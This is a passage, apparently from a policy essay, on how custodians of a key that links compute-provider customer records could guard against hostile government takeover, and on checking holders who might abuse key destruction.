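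Sometimes a hostile government takes over the whole institution. When the Taliban captured Kabul in 2021, it gained access to government databases that the United States had helped build. MIT Technology Review reported that one of them contained about half a million records on Afghan soldiers and police officers, and that people who had worked on it knew of no plan to delete the records if the government fell.

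A compute custodian could prepare for such a takeover by arranging for the key holders to destroy the central key. It would lose little by doing so, because the key holders could later rebuild the file from the providers' records. The new rulers could still seize the records of any providers within their reach, but they would have to work out which accounts at different providers belonged to the same customer.

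Holders could also abuse the power to destroy the key. Three who wanted to protect customer 217 could claim an emergency, destroy the key, and delay the investigation until the customer's training run had ended. The law should therefore require them to explain the destruction to a judge immediately. It should also let the regulator ask that judge for an order to the provider while the holders create a new key.
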